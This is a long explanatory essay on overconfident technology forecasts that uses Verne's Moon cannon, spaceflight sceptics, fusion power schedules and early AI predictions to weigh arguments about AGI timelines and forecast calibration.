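# Overconfident technology forecasts in history, from Verne's Moon cannon to AI timelines

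## What a technology forecast claims and the ways it can fail

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines and techniques people will have, and when. The practice is more than a century old, but it grew into a discipline only after the Second World War, when, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. People now cite famous forecasting mistakes in a dispute about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities.

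The argument from past forecasts is that experts once wrongly said some great technology was near, so the experts who say the same of human-level AI today deserve little trust.

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes it as AI that matches people at all the cognitive tasks they can perform, unlike narrow systems, which do one job, such as recognising images or transcribing speech. An AI timeline is a forecast, or a spread of probabilities over years, of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Timelines have grown shorter. In the 2010s the median estimate among AI researchers was in the second half of this century. Early in 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave it "5 years, give or take". In three other forecasts reported that April in The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024),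 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said within five years, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said three years, and Elon Musk said the end of 2025.

Set out as premises, the argument from past failure runs like this:

1. Well-informed people have often said with confidence that a transformative technology (one that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or, more loosely, of flight) was near, or that a known device would deliver it.
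2. Most of those forecasts failed. The technology came decades late, came by other means, or did not come.
3. Present forecasts of AGI resemble the failed ones in whatever made them fail.
4. So present forecasts of AGI deserve little trust.

There are many examples of misplaced confidence in AI. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a repeating cycle of overconfidence and disappointment, with the self-driving cars promised for 2020 as the most recent example. In 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that inflated hopes could lead to a backlash and a loss of funding, known as an "AI winter". One began about five years later.

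The word "most" is harder to defend, because experts have also been too pessimistic. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) concedes that experts confidently called flight and spaceflight impossible and were soon proved wrong. A list of forecasts that predicted technologies too early, however long, leaves out such cases.

It is also unclear what "little trust" should mean in practice. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes Peter Bentley, who doubts that machines far beyond human ability are coming, as saying that predictions, even by world experts, are almost always "completely wrong". The survey replies that this is a reason to prepare for such machines, since a confident claim that they will not come is also a prediction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes past mistakes in both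 directions as a reason for caution about any single trajectory, but still treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. Distrust can therefore lead a forecaster to move a date later or to widen the range around it, which are different corrections. For example, widening a narrow range centred on 2060 makes 2030 more probable.

### The parts of a forecast

The National Research Council defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of diffusion of a useful machine or process. To check a forecast against events, we need only four parts of it: what will happen, by when, how likely it is, and how it will come about. A forecast can be wrong about any one of these and right about the others.

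Forecasts are often unclear about what will happen because people define the same word differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind use a stricter standard, so a machine could meet RAND's definition but not theirs. They require a system to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

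Forecasts can differ in the event they predict as well as in the threshold they set. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it enters widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on jobs or productivity. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Survey answers also depend on which event is being predicted. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116.

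A forecaster can also predict a technology correctly but get the date wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* reviews a table of future inventions by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It judges his forecasts of personal radios, translating machines and limited AI to be decent, and perhaps that of efficient electrical storage, but notes that two of the four arrived far later than he predicted. Shah and colleagues report that in 1970 the statistician I. J. Good projected a machine of roughly human ability in 1993, give or take ten years. No such machine existed by 2003, the end of his range.

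A wrong probability is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose an engineer gives a new rocket a 99% chance of reaching orbit on its first launch, when rockets of that kind succeed about half the time. If the launch succeeds, the forecast was right about the event and the date, but the probability was still far too high, and nobody could learn that from one launch.

A forecast can also be right about the outcome but wrong about the route. The stock example is Jules Verne's fictional cannon to the Moon, since people did go there, but by rocket. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, makes a similar distinction about AI today. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he doubts that large language models, which learn by predicting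 text, will get there. He argues that the physical world contains too much detail for any system to predict in full, so a machine needs to learn abstract representations and make its predictions about those.

A mistake about the route to a technology does more damage to a forecast if the date was based on that route. I. J. Good based his date on the number of neurons in the brain and the steady shrinking of components. If a machine's ability does not follow from its component count, his date loses its support, although the machine might still have arrived on time by luck.

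Many mistakes about route begin with an enabling technology, which a later technology needs but which is not enough to produce it. The light engine was one for the aeroplane. LeCun gives another example, though he doesn't use the term. When convolutional neural networks, a design suited to images, became the leading method for image recognition around 2013, people grew excited about self-driving cars. Within a few years the same networks were running automatic emergency brakes, which are now mandatory in Europe, but the self-driving cars promised for 2020 had not arrived when Mitchell wrote in 2021. Enthusiasts correctly expected the networks to change cars quickly but overestimated how much of the driving they could do.

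### Too early is not the same as overconfident

A forecast is too early or too late depending on whether its date falls before or after the event. Overconfidence is a separate fault, which means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 1, or ranges narrower, than the forecaster's record of being right justifies. Someone who gives a 30% chance to an event that never happens may have made no mistake, because events given a 30% chance should fail to happen seven times in ten.

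The test for overconfidence is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten devices an 80% chance of being on sale by a stated year, about eight will be. A historian could list the other two as bad predictions, but about two failures in ten are what 80% implies. If only five of the devices were on sale by then, the 50% hit rate would be some evidence that the forecaster was overconfident.

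Ten forecasts are still very few. If each device really has an 80% chance, independently of the rest, exactly eight will succeed only about 30% of the time. Six or fewer will succeed about 12% of the time, and five or fewer about 3%. Six out of ten would therefore be weak evidence against her. If all ten devices instead need the same cheap battery, they may fail together, and the ten forecasts then carry little more information than one.

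A forecast can also give a median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If she is well calibrated, about half of her median dates will be too early. Forecasters can be overconfident that something will happen or that it will not. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, was overconfident that nuclear reactions would not provide power, and dismissed the hope as "moonshine".

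Judging whether a forecast was overconfident requires a probability, and the best-known forecasts seldom include one. Altman adds "give or take" but does not say how often he expects to be outside the range. Musk's date has passed, and Sarma and colleagues, writing in 2026, still state that AGI has not arrived, so by their definition he was too early. Whether he was overconfident depends on how likely he thought his forecast was, and he is not reported to have given a probability. The miss would count heavily against him if he had said 95%, but hardly at all if he had said 20%. People who call such forecasts overconfident usually infer the probability from the speaker's tone, which may be fair but does not measure it.

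Shah and colleagues report that in October 2024, users of Metaculus, a website where people pool their forecasts, gave an 80% probability that an AI would pass a particular conversation test by 2029. In the test, three judges each hold two-hour interviews with an AI and with three people, and the AI passes if it convinces at least two of the judges that it is human. Anyone will be able to score this forecast because it has a target, a deadline and a probability, even though it doesn't specify how an AI would reach the target.

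Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions but poorly calibrated on long, vague ones, and that no forecast of AGI has yet resolved. In its report, the National Research Council observes more generally that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. It prefers to judge forecasts by whether they lead to better decisions, but admits that this also takes hindsight.

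### Which past cases count

AGI has no track record of its own, so anyone arguing from past failure has to use the track records of other technologies. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate its chances.

Much of the argument is over which reference class to use. Compared with earlier promises about AI, AGI looks likely to follow Mitchell's cycle of boom and winter. Compared with technologies that experts called impossible, it makes the doubters look rash. Electricity suggests that the invention may come on time and its economic effects decades later. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies are of limited value here because AGI is unprecedented. If so, optimists also have no precedent for a quick arrival.

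One way to make the choice of analogies less arbitrary is a procedure by the forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong, which the National Research Council describes. An administrator defines the target and recruits at least five experts. The experts list as many analogies as they can, and only afterwards rate how similar each one is to the target and match the outcomes. A rule fixed beforehand, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy, then turns the ratings into a forecast. Choosing a favourite blunder first and then looking for similarities reverses this order.

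Different kinds of evidence also bear on different premises. A single case can show how a failure happened, but not how common such failures are, since people tend to retell the striking ones. Estimating how common they are requires a sample of old forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes. Experiments on how people predict can help explain why they go wrong. A formal argument shows what follows from its premises, including how much a given record of failure should lower the odds of a new forecast. Its conclusions are only as reliable as those premises.

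### Two camps and their histories

The choice of cases often reflects a broader view of how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over AI's future rest largely on such views and much less on technical facts. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", a looser group who doubt that AI can or will do so.

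Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was sure it would come, and wrote in 1983 that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted but that this was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that each technology follows an S-curve, with rapid growth and then a plateau, but holds that every new curve is steeper than the last, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Weak transformationalists claim only that the change is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he considers probable but not guaranteed.

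Strong skepticism is a view about forecasting more than about AI. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden hold that nobody can make meaningful long-range forecasts of technology, or that shorter-range ones deserve priority. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Weak skeptics will make long-range forecasts but dispute the rate or the model. Theodore Modis, the main example, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential.

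Both kinds of curve have produced wrong forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, an estimate he called notional. Adoption in the United States is now near 92%.

Weak skeptics can use past forecasting failures to argue for a later AGI date, but strong skeptics can use them only to justify giving no date, because "forecasters have always been too early, so this will be late" is itself a long-range forecast based on a historical pattern.

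Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who they say must show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history will keep to its long-run pattern and that technology will go on advancing exponentially. The last demand seems too strong, because steady progress could also lead to AGI, only later, and LeCun expects human-level machines without appealing to a law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini also go too far in treating the underlying questions as beyond scientific proof, since Modis drew a checkable claim, the 72%, from a view of history, and it turned out to be wrong. Sarma and colleagues do give some support to their main point, writing that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

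## Jules Verne's Moon cannon, worked through

Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865) is a novel, and much of it is satire. Verne was making fun of his characters' overconfidence, not forecasting that people would reach the Moon by cannon. His heroes belong to the Gun Club of Baltimore, a society of artillerymen who have been idle since the American Civil War ended, and who have lost so many limbs that there is "not quite one arm between four persons". Their president, Impey Barbicane, proposes to fire a shell at the Moon and calls the means "simple, easy, certain, infallible". His audience applauds for ten minutes, and no newspaper in the story publishes any doubt about his plan.

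Verne gave the launch a date within the story, but he never said by what year real travellers would go, or how likely it was, so nobody can score him for calibration. According to Middletown Public Library's *Science Fiction Book Club* (2022), he strenuously rejected the label of a writer of "anticipations". In *Gordon Jones interview of JV*, he said that he had "merely made suggestions", and that the inventions people credited him with foreseeing would have come anyway.

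Verne defended the cannon in 1903, when a journalist asked him about H. G. Wells, whose *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) gets its travellers to the Moon with a substance that blocks gravity. According to *Jules Verne Re-visited* (Sherard, 1903), Verne said that Wells invented things while he used physics, since a cannonball fired from a cannon required no invention. He said of the gravity-proof metal, "Let him produce it."

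Verne had a point, since large guns, guncotton and aluminium all existed in 1865 and nobody has ever produced Wells's metal. But using real components didn't make his moonship workable, and his preference for known devices may be one reason he stuck with the gun.

### Twenty-two thousand times gravity

Verne came closest on the speed. In the novel, the Cambridge Observatory in Massachusetts advises the club that a shell will reach the Moon if it leaves the gun at 12,000 yards per second, or 10.97 km/s. Invention & Technology's *A Manned Moon Shot*, an engineering review of the book, puts escape velocity, the speed at which a body coasts away from the Earth for good, at 12,200 yards per second. Verne, who had help from a mathematician cousin, was within 2%. Even that small gap matters, because the height a shell reaches rises very steeply near escape velocity. Without air resistance, a shell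 fired at 12,000 yards per second would still stop about 170,000 km up, less than halfway to the Moon, and fall back.

Barbicane's gun is a cast-iron tube 900 feet long with a nine-foot bore, which his workmen cast upright in a pit in Florida. The shell is hollow aluminium and weighs 20,000 pounds. It sits on 400,000 pounds of guncotton, an explosive made by treating cotton with nitric acid. The charge fills the lowest 180 feet of the barrel and leaves the shell a little over 700 feet to accelerate. The club plans to send the shell up empty until a Frenchman asks to ride in it, and three men and two dogs eventually climb in.

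A body that starts from rest and accelerates evenly to a speed v over a length L has an acceleration of v²/2L. For 10,970 m/s and 274 metres of barrel, that is about 219,000 m/s², or 22,000 times Earth's gravity (g). Published figures vary because writers put different numbers into the same formula. *Invention & Technology* gets 28,000 g by counting only the 720 feet of barrel above the charge. *The Distributed-Injection Ballistic Launcher* (Gilreath, Fristrom and Molder, 1988) gets 50,000 g by assuming a muzzle speed of 1.5 times escape velocity, to allow for air resistance. All three figures are averages, and the peak soon after ignition would be higher.

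Any of these accelerations would kill the passengers. People can hardly move above 12 g, according to Gilreath and colleagues, and without very good support the human spine fails at around 25 g. At 28,000 g each traveller would weigh more than 2,000 tons. Verne saw the danger and gave them a floor resting on three feet of water. But a cushion helps only by lengthening the distance over which the passengers reach full speed, and adding three feet to the shell's 720 lowers their average acceleration by less than half a per cent.

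The same formula gives the length of a barrel that people could survive. At 3 g, roughly the most that astronauts felt during a space shuttle launch, the barrel would be about 2,000 km long and the ride would take six minutes. If the barrel were vertical, its top would be about five times as high as the orbit of the International Space Station.

### Why more powder does not help

Barbicane assumes that the strength of guns and the force of gunpowder are "practically unlimited", so a faster shell only needs more powder. Guncotton releases roughly 4 megajoules per kilogram, so his charge holds a little over 700 gigajoules, more than the about 550 gigajoules the shell would carry at full speed. But a gun cannot transfer most of its charge's energy to the shell, because the burnt gas has to move too, and here the gas weighs twenty times as much as the shell.

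Gas can push a shell only while it keeps up with it. As the shell speeds up, the gas behind it thins out and the pressure on its base drops. For an ideal gun, with an endless barrel and an endless supply of gas, the National Space Society gives that pressure as

P = P₀ × [1 − (γ − 1)U / 2a₀]^(2γ / (γ − 1))

where P₀ is the starting pressure, U is the shell's speed, a₀ is the speed of sound in the gas at the start, and γ is the ratio of the gas's specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume. The pressure falls to zero when U reaches 2a₀/(γ − 1), so no shell can go faster than that, however long the barrel. The speed of sound itself is √(γRT/M), as the National Space Society's *Gas Propellants* sets out, with R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and M the molecular mass.

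Reasonable round numbers for burnt powder are a γ of 1.25, a temperature of 3,000 K and a molecular mass of 25 grams per mole. These give a speed of sound of about 1,100 m/s, so even a perfect gun could reach only about 8.9 km/s, short of Verne's 11 km/s. By the time the projectile reaches 4 km/s, the pressure behind it has dropped to about 0.3% of its starting value, so a longer barrel adds very little speed. Gilreath and colleagues report that experiments generally reach only 30 to 40% of the theoretical maximum, or about 3 km/s here. They put the limit for powder guns at just under 4 km/s.

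The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 120 km away in 1918, fired its shells at 1,640 m/s, about 15% of the speed Verne's projectile needed and so about 2% of the energy per kilogram. Each shot wore so much steel from the barrel that the crew had to fire the shells in numbered order, each slightly wider than the last. After 65 rounds the barrel went back to the factory for reboring.

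A gun can reach a higher maximum speed with a different gas. Higgins (1999), in *Deep-undersea gas-gun launchers*, explains that the speed of sound in a gas depends on its temperature and molecular weight and hardly at all on its density, so the best propellant is light and hot. At room temperature, sound travels at 1,346 m/s in hydrogen and 347 m/s in air. Laboratory light-gas guns have reached 12 km/s, which is faster than Verne's shell, at accelerations of more than a million g. But the mass a gun can launch falls almost exponentially as the speed rises, so these guns fire only very small projectiles.

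Guncotton was also a poor choice in 1865. Galactic Library's *Conventional Guns*, a hobbyists' reference, notes that early guncotton detonated instead of burning steadily, so for some forty years people used it as an explosive and not in guns. Lighting 200 tons of it would most likely have burst Verne's cast-iron cannon.

### The air, and the guns that came later

Barbicane dismisses air resistance because the shell will cross the atmosphere in five seconds, but it still has to push aside the air in its path. The shell is nine feet wide and weighs 9 tonnes, and the column of air above it weighs about 60 tonnes. With a drag coefficient of 0.5, a fair guess for a blunt shell, it would leave the atmosphere at about a fifth of its launch speed, if it didn't burn up. Invention & Technology allows for the air by raising the required speed from 6.95 to 7.5 miles per second. That might be enough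 for a heavy, narrow projectile, but it looks much too small for a wide, hollow one.

In the 1920s members of the German Society for Space Travel checked Verne's design, partly for fun, and estimated that the shell would travel about 30 metres. One of them, Baron von Pirquet, then tried to redesign the gun so that something might survive the trip. According to Gilreath and colleagues, he moved it to a mountain 5 km high and narrowed the shell to 1.2 metres, which reduced the drag. He lengthened the barrel to 900 metres, but the acceleration would still be nearly 7,000 g. He also added side chambers that would fire in turn as the shell passed, to keep up the pressure behind it. The society still doubted that the gun would work. German engineers used side chambers again in the V-3, a gun built to shell London in the Second World War, but it never fired on the city.

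The most successful space gun was HARP, the High-Altitude Research Project, which McGill University and the US Army ran in the 1960s with a modified 16-inch naval gun. It sent probes of about 180 kg above 100 km, the usual boundary of space, and its record altitude was 180 km. A probe needs a launch speed of at least 1.85 km/s to coast that high. Budget cuts ended the work late in the decade. Gerald Bull, its leading engineer, later designed a much larger gun for Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but an assassin killed him before it was finished.

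SHARP, a light-gas gun at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, fired projectiles at nine times the speed of sound. After the project was cancelled, its leader, John Hunter, founded the Jules Verne Launcher Company in 1996 and later Quicklaunch, which aimed to shoot fuel and supplies into orbit. In 2012 Quicklaunch was still looking for $500 million to build its gun.

| Gun | Muzzle speed (m/s) | Share of Verne's speed |
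|---|---|---|
| Rodman Columbiad, the best gun the novel mentions | 730 | 7% |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 1,640 | 15% |
| HARP, 1960s | at least 1,850 | 17% |
| SHARP | about 3,000 | 27% |
| Laboratory light-gas guns, very small projectiles | up to 12,000 | 109% |

No gun has yet put anything into orbit. A shell fired from the ground below escape velocity follows a path that leads back to the ground, so to reach orbit it needs a small rocket to change course near the top. HARP and SHARP both ended when they lost funding, so their record doesn't prove that a gun could never launch freight, though the acceleration rules out passengers.

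### What a rocket does differently

A gun has to deliver all its speed within the barrel. A rocket carries its propellant with it and throws it backwards over several minutes, so it can accelerate gently and pass through the thickest air while it is still slow. Its final speed, before losses to gravity and drag, is

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at take-off and m₁ is the mass that remains when the propellant has gone. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published this rocket equation in 1903, the year in which Verne was defending his cannon to Sherard.

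By Gilreath and colleagues' figures, the space shuttle weighed about 1.8 million kg at lift-off, of which nearly 1.6 million was propellant, giving a mass ratio of about 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so a rocket with that ratio can reach more than twice the speed of its exhaust. A shell can never travel faster than the gas pushing it. The drawback is that eight-ninths of the rocket's mass at take-off is propellant.

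Verne came close to this solution. In his sequel, the travellers carry rockets that they mean to use as brakes when landing on the Moon. Invention & Technology notes that he correctly had the rockets carry their own oxygen so they could burn in space.

The three men usually credited with founding rocketry had all read Verne. Tsiolkovsky thought Verne had probably planted the first seeds of the idea. Hermann Oberth read the Moon novel in Transylvania at about eleven, worked out that the launch would crush the crew, and then looked for a gentler method. Robert Goddard, an American physicist, owed more to Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, though he knew Verne's novel too. These are the men's own recollections, so they are weak evidence that rocketry would have come later without Verne. Oberth's case does show that a bad design can be useful if someone works out exactly why it fails.

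Even with the rocket equation, nobody could have reached the Moon in 1865. The rockets of the day burned black powder, whose exhaust leaves at 1 km/s at best. At that exhaust speed, a rocket must start with nearly 60,000 times its final mass to reach 11 km/s. Nobody had yet liquefied oxygen (1877) or hydrogen (1898), two of the propellants that later took people to the Moon. Engineers also had no gyroscopic guidance, no radio to track a spacecraft and no electronic computer to correct its course.

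Barbicane's budget is also too small. He raises about $5.5 million, much of it from foreign subscribers, while the Apollo programme cost the US government about $25 billion. Apollo first landed people on the Moon in 1969, 104 years after the novel. A forecaster who judged the date by the progress of artillery would have been about a century too early.

### The sceptics of spaceflight

The novel's one sceptic, Captain Nicholl, is an armour-maker who bets Barbicane $15,000 in five wagers that the scheme will fail. Nicholl argues that the shell could not withstand the pressure in the barrel, which is a sound objection to the gun. He also argues that nobody can give any object a speed of 12,000 yards per second. That claim covers every method of launch, and his objections to the gun do not support it.

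Real sceptics made similar mistakes about rockets. In January 1920 *The New York Times* ran an editorial about a paper in which Goddard had suggested sending a rocket to the Moon. The editorial argued that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and that Goddard seemed to lack the knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools". But a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and Goddard's paper had already described test firings in a vacuum. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

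In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton tried to rule out every chemical method of leaving the Earth. He calculated that each gram needs about 15,000 calories to escape, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, and concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself. His numbers were about right, but the fuel does not have to leave the Earth. A rocket burns many grams of fuel and leaves them behind to send one gram away from the Earth, and the mass ratio in the rocket equation measures how many.

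Lee de Forest, whose vacuum tube had made radio amplification possible, had less excuse. In February 1957 he considered the right method, a multi-stage rocket carrying people to the Moon and back, and called it "a wild dream worthy of Jules Verne". He said it would never happen, regardless of future advances. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, and people landed on the Moon in 1969. De Forest could have defended a claim that nobody would go within five years, but he had no argument that covered all future advances.

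Proving that one method will fail is easier than proving that the goal is impossible. The formula v²/2L is enough to show that nobody will ride a 900-foot gun to the Moon. To show that nobody will get there at all, a sceptic has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, and that usually takes a law of nature. Anyone who uses the Moon as an analogy for AGI, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the technology analyst Benedict Evans do, has to distinguish these two claims. A careful reader in 1865 could have concluded that the gun would fail and, since black-powder rockets were hopeless too, that nobody would go soon, but the same calculations gave no reason to think that nobody would have gone by 1969.

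## Four case histories: fusion power, early AI, flight and nuclear energy

Unlike Verne, the physicists who promised fusion power in the 1950s and the computer scientists who promised thinking machines meant their forecasts seriously, but they expected success too early. Experts on flight in 1901 and on the atomic nucleus in 1933 made the opposite mistake and expected nothing useful for decades, if ever. Most of these people knew as much about their subject as anyone alive, and several had built the leading machines in their field.

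### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic energy programme, opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that fusion would be controlled within two decades. Gateway House, an Indian foreign-policy institute, quotes him as saying that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Scientific American reported the speech that October in similar terms. A trade magazine, Modern Power Systems, later described it as a prediction about generating electricity, which is much harder. The magazine adds that when a journalist at the next conference asked how long was left, Bhabha answered "twenty minus two". The conferences were three years apart, so the story may have been embellished.

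Bhabha based his forecast on the fact that the hydrogen bomb already worked and that no known principle ruled out controlled fusion. He called the engineering problems formidable. His argument gave good reason to think fusion power was possible, but no way to estimate how long it would take.

The difficulty was containing the fuel. Nuclei fuse readily only at around 100 million degrees, when hydrogen is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and physicists tried to contain it with magnetic fields. According to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), this proved much harder than they had hoped. By 1975 no machine had released as much energy as it took to heat the plasma. Bhabha's date was wrong. An experiment at Los Alamos had produced small bursts of controlled fusion in 1958, which fulfilled his forecast if it is read literally, but he also said that the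 world's energy problems would be solved for good, so he must have meant useful power.

In July 1976, during the energy crisis, the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published a more careful forecast, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. It offered five schedules, called Logics, each with its own level of funding and its own date for a demonstration reactor, a plant meant to lead directly to commercial ones.

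| Schedule | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Level research budget | Possibly never | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

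The planners worked forwards from existing machines and backwards from the reactor they wanted. They listed 21 problems, such as keeping impurities out of the plasma and finding materials that could survive in the reactor, and scheduled tests for each. They also warned that the dates depended on technical progress and on funding, which other people would decide.

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 set a goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000. But the energy crisis was ending, and Dean, who had chaired the planning group, writes that the government never implemented the Act. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists what Congress provided each year. In 1978 dollars, the budget was about $320 million in 1982, when Logic III required $755 million, and about $190 million in 1988, when Logic III required $879 million. From 1978 to 1998 the programme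 received about $4.5 billion, less than a third of the cost of Logic III. After 1979 it received less than even Logic II required, so it was closest to Logic I, the schedule that might never produce a reactor.

Some of the money paid for machines that never ran. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* describes a large device that took nearly a decade to build at the Livermore laboratory in California. Staff dedicated it on 21 February 1986, and the government shut it down the same day.

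ERDA forecast that a reactor would run in 1998, given Logic III funding and good technical results. The funding never came, so the absence of a reactor in 1998 neither refutes nor confirms the forecast. Anyone who told the public to expect fusion power by 2000 was also predicting that Congress would provide the money. Suppose a forecaster in 1976 thought the funding had a 30% chance of arriving, and that a reactor had a 60% chance of being ready by 2000 with the funding and almost no chance without it. Her overall probability should have been about 18%. Stating only the 60% would have misled anyone who wanted to know when to expect the electricity.

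Lack of money can also excuse any missed date, so the best evidence comes from fusion projects that were built. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981. (A tokamak holds its plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field.) It started in December 1982 and first ran on a full deuterium-tritium mixture in 1993. Rowberg notes that Congress repeatedly saw the date for demonstrating scientific feasibility put back. In 2004 Dean reported that the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, was meant to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It first did so in 2022. These delays suggest that a fully funded Logic III would also have run late, but they don't show by how much. Dean thinks a tokamak proposed around 1990 would probably have ignited by 2004 if Congress had paid for it, but he had helped plan the programme, and nobody can test the claim.

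Scientists nevertheless made great progress. Rowberg reports that the fusion power produced in tokamaks rose nearly a trillionfold in 30 years. The usual measure of progress is Q, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. By 2000 the best machines had reached a Q of about 0.6, and a working reactor needs more than 10. Even so, official target dates slipped. In 1990 a government panel recommended 2025 for a demonstration plant, assuming a budget that never came. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the goal in 1995 was still 2025, with commercial plants by about 2040. By 2000 the Department of Energy had no target date for commercial fusion power.

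On 5 December 2022 the laser at Livermore delivered 2.05 megajoules to its target, a small metal cylinder with a fuel capsule inside, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser delivered to the target. But the laser had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, still under 3%. The 2022 result showed that this gain is physically possible, but a power plant would also need far more efficient lasers that fire several times a second instead of a few times a week.

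ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, is designed to reach a Q of 10, though it will not generate electricity. When its members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation to 2039. Private companies have announced much earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), once aimed to have its SPARC tokamak running in 2025, then moved its target for net energy to 2027, with a power plant in Virginia to follow in the early 2030s. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. As of October 2026, the 2027 and 2028 deadlines have not passed, so nobody can score them yet. The companies also announced these targets while seeking investors and customers, and gave no probabilities.

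### Early AI

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, told an audience of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and computers would write music that critics valued. When he and his collaborator Allen Newell published the talk in 1958, it included two more ten-year predictions: a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Their main evidence was their own program, the Logic Theorist, which had proved dozens of theorems from a standard work on logic.

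Computers did become the best chess players, but thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, while Simon and Newell had expected programs to rely on rules of thumb like those of human players. They were also wrong about what the victory would mean. Deep Blue could only play chess, but the young AI scientists had thought great chess would reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

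Simon's most famous forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when a book of his essays reprinted it, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also thinks the forecast is less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as driving earth-moving machines. This is only a partial defence, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines do every job better. Simon made his prediction about jobs separately from his technical prediction, which was still that machines would be able to do "any work".

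In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33, and lived until 2016. The word "may" makes the claim hard to prove wrong. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s with the problem still unsolved.

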